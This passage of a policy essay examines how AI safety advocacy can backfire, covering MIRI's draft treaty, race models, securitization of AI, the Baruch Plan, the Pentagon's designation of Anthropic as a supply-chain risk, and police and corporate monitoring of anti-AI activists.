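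Others question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an assessment of the plan for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may risk continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. The delay might help, but the protection would also make the project harder for outsiders to inspect.

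RAND researchers have suggested less aggressive ways to avoid a conflict. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and reassurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States better able to withstand a rival's advances. That could reduce hostility between rivals in a race, since losing would be less disastrous. But the strategy is not meant to slow AI down, and it offers little protection against a superintelligence that nobody can control.

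### What inspectors would have to check

MIRI's draft treaty would rely on inspection to avoid the guesswork of mutual sabotage. It would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model, requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 and banning those above 10^24. OpenAI used more than 10^25 to train GPT-4, so the ban would cover runs a tenth of that size.

To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. MIRI proposes that states move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. Inspectors would watch chip factories and approve sales. They would also look for existing chips with the help of intelligence agencies, records of power use and whistleblowers. MIRI does not think asking owners to register their chips would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume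 the other was hiding some.

Under the treaty, the United States and China would also each keep using their own spies, and any party could request an inspection at short notice. A country accused of a breach would have five days to respond. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and let the others verify that it had not kept the means to build superintelligence. A government determined to win the race might ignore that last requirement, and the treaty's sanctions and, eventually, its provisions on force would then apply.

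The most controversial part of the proposed treaty is a ban on some research into more efficient algorithms and chips. The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a legal training run could achieve what would take 243 times as much computing power today. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which the ban is meant to prevent. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough to check through interviews and tips.

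These measures address several of Belrose's objections. Restrictions on chips would limit an overhang, and global enforcement would leave fewer places for the work to move. But data centres would still exist, so a state that broke the agreement could resume training quickly. The drafters considered destroying the chips, which might mean a state that cheated needed a decade to rebuild, but rejected the idea partly to preserve useful AI services. They also admit that a government might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence itself.

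In the race game, teams take more risks when they know more about their rivals. This doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because the game assumes that every team keeps racing, whereas inspectors under the treaty would be checking that nobody was. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest agreements as a way to escape the race to the bottom.

### Can half measures do more harm than strong ones?

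A rule can reduce safety even when there is no foreign rival or secret laboratory. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on the same product in turn. The first builds a general AI model and makes it safe to some degree. The second adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement. They share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

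In the simplest version, with costs and revenue set to 1, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the government requires a level of at least 0.49, but only from the second company, the first can stop spending on safety because it knows the law will make the second do the work. The second then raises the level from zero to 0.49 and stops, so the rule makes the product slightly less safe.

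The loss can be larger if the companies split the revenue equally. In that case, the paper's formulas imply that a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, because the first company would earn more by continuing to invest. A minimum of 0.5 or above could not reduce safety as long as the companies still made the product. The harmful minimums are therefore those set a little below what the companies would have done anyway.

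Laufer and colleagues then consider a rule that requires 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the second. Safety doubles to 1. With an equal split, each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to do its share. Without the rule, the second company would be tempted to save money after the first had paid for its part.

This supports the claim that half measures can do more harm than strong ones, but only under the model's assumptions that customers pay for safety, companies obey the law, and no rival abroad could take the business. Which company the rule applies to matters as much as how strict it is, since the weak rule did harm by letting the first company avoid responsibility. SB 53, California's disclosure law, avoids this problem because it applies to the developers of the largest models.

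A partial pause can backfire in a similar way, because it restrains the companies that would have been fairly careful and leaves others free. Limits on training that ignore chips or algorithms have the same weakness. A stricter or broader measure would avoid either problem if governments could enforce it. But a strong law with poor enforcement is a half measure in practice, and campaigners cannot choose which parts of their proposal survive negotiation. MIRI would begin with steps that are useful even if nothing follows, such as a hotline between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. Campaigners worried about half measures could likewise order their demands so that each limit leaves people no worse off if the next never comes.

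### Warnings that attracted competitors

The clearest evidence that safety advocates have sped up AI development involves their warnings rather than a ban. Advocates who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone must first convince people that someone could build it, and some of those people decide to build it themselves.

In February 2015 Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he helped found OpenAI, which said it would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

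Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and he had a reason to suggest that his opponents shared the responsibility, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI began. Elon Musk, another of its founders, had also warned about AI for years. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he incorporated the AI company xAI. MIRI's drafters report that he explained this by saying the race would happen even without him. Some of these people might have entered the field anyway, and a founder who fears AI may run a safer company. But in the race game, each new company raises n, and the others have to respond.

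Warnings about a dangerous technology can also lead a state to develop it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American research that led to the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to building a bomb. There is less evidence that warnings of extinction have made a government race to build AI, since politicians already had commercial and military reasons to want advanced AI. The nearest example is J.D. Vance's worry, after he read *AI 2027*, that China would not join a pause.

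## What can follow when AI is treated as a national security threat

People who warn governments that AI could end humanity may be unable to control how those governments respond. Szilard's warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb helped lead the United States to build its own. By July 1945 he was petitioning President Truman to hold back from using it, but generals and politicians had long since taken over the decision.

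### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. A speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares a threat to the survival of something, often the state but possibly an industry, a religion or the climate. If the audience, such as the public or the military leadership, accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures, from mass surveillance to war.

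The size of a danger does not determine whether governments take extreme measures against it. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but of the two, only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another example. If pollution from a power station near a border killed ten of a neighbouring country's citizens a year, nobody would expect that country to bomb it, but if a missile killed five, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

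Even though Yudkowsky wants a treaty, he tells governments that humanity is in mortal danger and asks them to take extraordinary measures, including a ban on a whole line of research and, as a last resort, airstrikes. Legislatures would debate and ratify the treaty in the normal way, but some of the actions it allowed would still be extraordinary. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement named no measures, so any official who accepted it could choose their own.

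Researchers and campaigners rarely have the authority to establish an issue as a security threat by themselves. They need presidents and generals to repeat the warning, and a president may change what the warning is meant to protect.

### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

A government that treats powerful AI as a threat to the nation can use warnings about it to justify a faster national programme, classified research and military control of laboratories. The same warnings give rival states reason to cooperate if they treat AI as a threat to all of humanity, since they would all be victims.

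*Against Aschenbrenner* criticises *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for putting the nation first. It counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in the series. Word counts are a crude measure, but Aschenbrenner also wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman show in *The Manhattan Trap* how a government could knowingly risk extinction for national security. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. They will therefore build it, preferring a 10% risk to a 20% one.

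Someone who cared only about human survival would reach the opposite conclusion. If a Chinese system were equally hard to control, holding back would leave an extinction risk of 20% × 10%, or 2%, instead of 10%. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly reasoned this way about the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

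The response also depends on what people think the threat is.

| What needs protecting | If the threat is a rival with powerful AI | If the threat is AI that nobody can control |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | A faster national programme, secrecy and military control | Mutual restraint, if each side expects the other to hold back |
| Humanity | A race by one group of countries that claims to act for everyone | A treaty or a shared international project |

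Calls for a global ban present superintelligence itself as the threat, so they may be less likely to start a race than a much milder warning about falling behind China. But they also draw attention to its power, which could make officials want to have it first, much as earlier warnings may have drawn some founders of AI companies into the field.

### Why great powers rarely treat a threat as shared

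Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied why states fail to act together against threats to all of humanity. He called this "macrosecuritization failure". Buzan and Wæver had observed in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) that it is hard to find an audience for security claims above the level of states, which readily see one another as threats. There is no world government to act for humanity, so Sears concluded that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

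Nathan Sears argued in his dissertation, according to the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that three factors influence how states see a threat: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups can influence the government, and what leaders believe. If these favour national security, states fear a rival more than the shared danger. His three main case studies were atomic energy, biological weapons and AI.

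*Against Aschenbrenner* reports that Sears examined ten cases and found at least partial success in four: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. These successes are weak evidence that speaking for humanity caused them. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer gave no military advantage. The United States had renounced biological weapons before it signed the convention against them, and the Soviet Union signed but secretly kept its own. Perhaps states speak for humanity most readily when they give up little power by doing so. Superintelligence would then be one of the hardest cases, because governments expect it to bring them so much power.

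### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, was considering a plan for an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons anywhere in the world. The plan, recommended by a panel guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, was at least as drastic as most proposals for AI today. Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, kept most of it but added punishments for violators that no country could veto. He presented the revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June.

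Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons before considering enforcement. The United States would not give up its bombs without controls, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that neither side showed any inclination to change its position in the next six months. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

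The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without its punishments, though they look like a classic case of backfire. The earlier plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspectors, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

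American support was also weak. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that by mid-1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

The episode fits Sears's account, since both governments put national survival first. It does not show that describing the bomb differently would have changed their minds. Americans feared Soviet troops in Europe and the Soviet Union feared an American nuclear monopoly, and both fears had some basis. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a 2026 journal article building on Sears's work, adds that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control. By the time people widely recognised the danger, states had built so much around nuclear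 weapons that removing them was costly and difficult.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can still take some encouragement from 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals that would normally seem naive or extreme can become official policy, though support for them "can be tenuous and cynical". They also warn against relying too heavily on the nuclear comparison. Private companies develop most AI, its civilian uses are far more valuable than those of atomic energy were in the 1940s, and violations are harder to detect. No AI disaster has yet shocked the world as Hiroshima did.

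### When national interest favours restraint

Sears hoped that states would come to see security as the survival of humanity, but Katzke and Futerman think ordinary national self-interest could be enough. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this.

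They argue that, on those assumptions, a race endangers even the winner. A rival that expects to lose might attack before the project is finished. A sudden leap in ability large enough to overwhelm every other military would leave very little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system obeyed its operators, those few people would have so much power over their own country that a coup would become much easier. The speed and secrecy of a race would make this worse.

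Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, about 11%. With these numbers, inspectors could miss some violations and still make cheating unlikely enough for each side to keep that modest level of trust.

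The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2 points. If a president believed the United States could control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world, he might value racing alone at 12 instead. Racing would then be worth 1 + 11p, which is always more than 10p, so he would race however much he trusted China. A warning that convinces leaders only of AI's power can push them towards this view. To encourage restraint, it must also convince them that the winner might lose control of the AI.

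*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely. But self-interest could lead to a moratorium only if leaders agreed about the danger, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced in 1946.

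### Whether safety warnings brought in the military

China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing their military uses. The restrictions came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months before the pause letter, so the public warnings of extinction that followed cannot have caused them.

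Quieter safety advocates may have had some influence on the policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank founded largely with money from Open Philanthropy, had studied controls on chips, and its founding director joined the Biden White House in 2021. But these were experts advising officials, and concern about China's military could explain the policy without them.

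American policy since then has mostly been about staying ahead. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China rather than AI, and his administration called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. The strategy kept some of the safety researchers' work by directing a government centre to test leading models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and weapons. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to use AI for scientific research at national laboratories, not to build superintelligence.

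China's government presents itself as more cooperative than the United States. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese leaders talk about safety, but international rules could also help China by restraining the American companies ahead of it. In August the government set out plans to spread AI through the economy, and China's military is adopting AI too. Commercial and military interests explain most of what both countries have done.

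The US and Chinese governments have agreed on one narrow limit on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each leader could see the danger of leaving that decision to a machine while still putting his own country first.

Safety advocates have sometimes encouraged the national security view. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins with AI's effects on national security and the balance of power. Hendrycks directs the organisation that published the 2023 extinction statement, and Wang's company had recently won a major defence contract, as Leicht notes in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. This makes it hard to say whose concerns shaped the strategy. Leicht argues that nobody should treat AI's move into national security as inevitable.

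Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia good reason to fear an American project. If safety advocates have contributed to AI being treated as a national security threat, the clearest examples come from people close to governments and AI companies, not from protesters or supporters of a ban.

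### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Governments can also apply exceptional security measures to the companies that build AI. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Anthropic later refused to remove two restrictions on using Claude, one on lethal autonomous warfare and the other on surveillance of American citizens. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement rules, but it instead invoked a rarely used law on supply-chain security.

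According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

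In securitization theory's terms, Hegseth was the speaker, the nation was what needed protecting, and Anthropic, an American company, was the threat. The courts were part of the audience, and they disagreed. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had made two designations under separate laws, so the company had to challenge them in different courts.

On 27 August the California court set aside one designation, calling the government's record "slim". The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the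 appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

The appeals court had deferred to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts often defer to the government in wartime, as securitization theory would predict.

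Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that the military faces uncertainty if a company it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to find another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for non-military work.

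Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Warnings of extinction seem to have played little part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about weapons and surveillance. No protest or demand for a ban had provoked it. The Pentagon's wish to decide how it used a military tool is enough to explain the conflict. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have made officials more hostile, since Sacks had accused the company months earlier of opposing the administration, but that effect is hard to separate from the argument over the contract.

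The designation could still harm safety. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that has watched this case may hesitate to limit how the military uses its models, whatever its views on superintelligence.

### What security agencies could contribute

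Some researchers want security agencies to take AI more seriously. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, including a loss of control, by borrowing from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Officials in those fields, unlike most AI regulators, are used to preparing for dangers whose timing and form are unknown.

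Security agencies could also protect AI models from theft. Anyone who copies the numbers that make up a model gets the result of the developer's work at very little cost, and few companies can keep out a foreign intelligence service. But Katzke and Futerman point out that very strict security may drive away talented researchers, and that putting all the work in one place makes it easier to attack. Secrets could still leak, as they did when Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project.

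National security agencies may be most useful for checking whether other countries keep an agreement. Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would largely avoid this problem, at least while building superintelligence requires data centres large enough for satellites to detect.

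Support from security officials could also help a treaty politically. Zaidi and Dafoe think international control may need the backing of people who care mainly about national power. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists loss of control to a rogue superintelligence as a security risk and says that rival countries will probably have to cooperate. Some scholars similarly want governments to treat climate change as a security threat because ordinary politics has mobilised too few resources against it.

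*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends managing AI's risks through conventional policymaking and argues that this would produce more lasting cooperation. This approach makes sense for safety tests and incident reports, which need no emergency powers. But a civilian regulator cannot find out what is happening in another country's military laboratory, so checking compliance with a treaty on superintelligence would require help from intelligence agencies. Those agencies might also be protecting their own government's secret AI project, and they could classify the evidence that outside scientists would need to judge whether either country was complying.

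## How governments and companies treat activists as a threat

Police intelligence units in the United States are watching people who oppose AI. An attack can lead to this kind of monitoring. Officials may label the violence with a term, such as "anti-tech extremism", that also covers milder acts and opinions. Analysts then look for early signs of it, and because attacks are rare, most of what they find is lawful. Groups that have broken no law may face legal bills or new limits on protest, or lose donors and volunteers.

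Repression means surveillance, prosecution, restriction or intimidation that makes activism harder or riskier. It counts as backfire from extreme acts only to the extent that those acts caused it. Agencies and companies also have their own reasons to watch critics, and some were doing so before anyone attacked an AI executive.

### Police warnings about "anti-tech extremism"

Officials responded within days to the firebombing at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the US attorney, Craig Missakian, promised to treat it as "an act of domestic terrorism". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, extended the concern from violence to speech, asking the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some police had begun to connect criticism of AI with terrorism months before the attack.

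In May 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* summarises the findings. WIRED noted that neither the FBI nor the department had used the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in its public reports on domestic extremism, so the category seems fairly new.

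Government monitoring covers a wide range of people. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that disruption from AI over the next five years might fuel large protests that turn into unrest and extremist violence. The bureau also highlighted the case of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI and reported links to several killings. At the other end of the range, several fusion centers were following town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers.

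The killings took place between 2022 and January 2025, and none was an attack on an AI company. But LaSota had belonged to the same San Francisco Bay Area circles as many AI safety researchers, so police had some reason to associate fear of AI with violence before the firebombing.

In December 2025, four months before the firebombing, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department issued an alert that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres. The center's analysts admitted that they had no specific information about plans to do so in the area. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) published the alert's contents, and The Philadelphia Inquirer later confirmed the document.

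Much of the analysts' evidence came from social media. One person wanted to "burn down" data centres, and an anonymous post on an anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The analysts also included a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centres. Commenters under one copy had discussed a proposed Amazon site as a possible target, but The Intercept found other copies unrelated to any particular building.

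The alert listed signs that the threat might be growing, including small acts of vandalism but also "disruptive First Amendment activity" (protest and speech that the US Constitution protects), calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Complaints about electricity bills are almost useless for finding terrorists. If a million people in a region criticised data centres and ten of them would consider an attack, analysts watching the critics would be watching 99,999 harmless people for every dangerous one.

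A police spokesman told The Intercept that the center respected peaceful advocacy and that its assessments did not treat lawful speech as criminal. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend violence and other federal crimes. Nothing in the alert suggests that police arrested or questioned anyone over these posts, but Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, worried that people would become afraid to speak.

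Long before the dispute over AI, fusion centers issued warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because a state security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups including anti-fracking activists.

### Memorandum 7

Trump gave federal agencies a broader mandate in the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 7. He issued it on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum attributes political violence to organised campaigns and lists "anti-capitalism" among the beliefs behind them. It does not mention AI or technology, but opponents of AI companies could fit its description of those campaigns even if they do not object to capitalism.

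In the memorandum, the president asks the attorney general to prioritize "politically motivated terrorist acts", and the examples include trespass as well as assault and rioting. A literal reading could cover the 13 students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office. Federal law defines domestic terrorism more narrowly, as criminal acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate the public or coerce the government. A president cannot change that definition by memorandum, but he can influence which cases investigators choose.

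The provisions about money may matter more to AI safety groups. Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring FBI agents together with other police, must investigate the funders, officers and employees of organisations that sponsor or aid political violence. The Treasury must trace the funds, and the tax authority must ensure that no tax-exempt body finances violence, even indirectly. Agents must also question suspects about who paid for their activities before prosecutors agree a plea deal.

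A donor who has never supported violence should be safe from prosecution, but an inquiry can be expensive even if it finds nothing. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) warned that nonprofits and donors engaged in advocacy would face scrutiny. A few donors fund much of the AI safety cause, so an investigation of one could leave many unrelated groups short of money. Neither Gizmodo nor The Intercept describes such an investigation.

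On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies instructions for carrying out the memorandum, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. Civil liberties groups had already objected to the memorandum. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argued that Trump was adding nonprofits and activists to his list of domestic enemies.

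Data on political violence give limited support to the memorandum's emphasis on the left. In *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, published on the same day as the memorandum, McCabe (2025) found that left-wing violence had risen over the previous decade, but from very low levels, and was still well below the historical levels of right-wing and jihadist violence.

The memorandum predates the firebombing by almost seven months, so it cannot have been a response to it. It gave officials a way to handle such an attack, and its focus on funders and networks made them more likely to look beyond the attacker.

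### Counting the attacks

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks against AI. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) says that researchers have not built a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks and that many records misclassify them. It gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom databases often label an environmentalist although he waged a bombing campaign against modern technology. If researchers reclassify old cases, the recorded number of anti-technology attacks will rise even if there are no new attacks.

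Besides the firebombing, Lubrano lists four incidents from the first months of 2026. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who backed a data centre. An anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges in France, cutting power to arms factories. Italian police detained an admirer of Kaczynski in Rome on suspicion of planning attacks. The group Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin. Lubrano treats these events as part of a quiet escalation over several years, but none of the four has a reported link to fear that AI will cause human extinction.

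Terrorism researchers are now paying more attention to AI as a motive. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage called for this in an April 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. According to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), he argues that the field has studied how terrorists might misuse AI but neglected how AI itself might contribute to political violence. In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which examined the attacks so far and compared them with the way earlier terrorist causes emerged.

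A few attacks by people with different motives justify protecting likely targets, but they are much weaker evidence of a single movement that police could find by watching AI's critics. Lubrano himself recommends strengthening infrastructure, better protecting executives and researchers, and engaging with lawful critics.

### What Anthropic monitors

AI companies also collect information about people who oppose them. In September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an "extensive monitoring system" for activists. He relied on a job advertisement, a podcast and the company's earlier comments to the press. The advertisement, from August, offered an analyst $180,000 to $230,000 a year to investigate global threats, and listed "activism" along with terrorism, crime and attacks by foreign states.

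In the 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who managed Anthropic's security operations center, described an executive's visit to a large city. Samdesk, a risk-detection company, warned Anthropic that the organisers of a protest had moved it earlier, which gave the security team about an hour to act. The team planned another route and took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Ellison said this had happened the year before, which suggests Anthropic was following protests in 2024.

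Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, and one of Anthropic's managers described the aim as "predictive and preventative" work against threats. The company did not reply to Boguslaw, but it had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it used a "person-of-interest process" to track worrying behaviour over time and notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it had reported to police.

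Anthropic has some reason to be careful. On 15 April 2026, five days after the firebombing, a man carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it followed an employee into the company's lobby. According to The Currency, which carried the Journal's report, he told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence.

In another case, a company reported someone to police who may have posed no danger. Anthropic told police in 2025 that a user had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the company refused to give police the messages, so they could not judge the threat themselves. They did not arrest the man, who later said he had been joking. Eric Goldman,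 a law professor at Santa Clara University, pointed out that a company may be liable if it ignores a threat and someone dies. It risks much less by reporting a harmless person, so it has an incentive to report too many people.

The evidence shows that Anthropic tracks protests near its executives, keeps records on people it considers threatening, and wanted an analyst to study activism. It does not show that the company keeps files on peaceful campaigners in general. AlterNet reports that SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in one year, twice as much as two years earlier, and that leading AI companies are hiring counter-terrorism experts.

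### Radical environmentalists in the United States

Lawful groups have been treated as a threat before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, supporters of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front burned buildings and released animals from farms and laboratories. One of the fires, at a Colorado ski resort in 1998, did about $12 million of damage. In 2005 an FBI official told the Senate that these activists had claimed more than 1,200 crimes since 1990 and were the country's main domestic terrorism threat. They had killed nobody in the United States, while the Oklahoma City bombing had killed 168 people ten years earlier.

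The FBI's investigation, Operation Backfire, led to the indictment of 11 people in January 2006. A judge in Oregon sentenced ten members of the network to about three to 13 years in prison and treated some of their arsons as terrorism.

In November 2006, Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act with almost no opposition. A 1992 law already protected farms, laboratories and other businesses that use animals. The new law extended protection to companies that deal with those businesses, such as insurers, and covered threats that put people in reasonable fear of serious injury. It explicitly excluded peaceful picketing and other protected speech.

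Prosecutors did not always distinguish clearly between crime and lawful protest. In August 2008 someone firebombed the home of one scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the car of another. Six months later the FBI arrested four activists for allegedly intimidating researchers during earlier protests at the researchers' homes, not for the firebombings. A judge dismissed the charges in 2010 because prosecutors had not specified what the four had done that was illegal.

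Other activists said the law had frightened them out of lawful protest. Five of them challenged it in *Blum v. Holder*, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in 2014 because it found that the law did not cover the peaceful acts they wanted to carry out. The ruling helped lawful groups by narrowing the law, but it also meant that the courts would not treat the activists' fear as an injury.

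In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of well-known organisations, including Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. He found no evidence that agents had targeted the groups for their opinions. He did find that agents had opened some investigations on weak grounds and kept some open too long. Agents had also classified nonviolent civil disobedience as possible terrorism, which put some activists on a watchlist.

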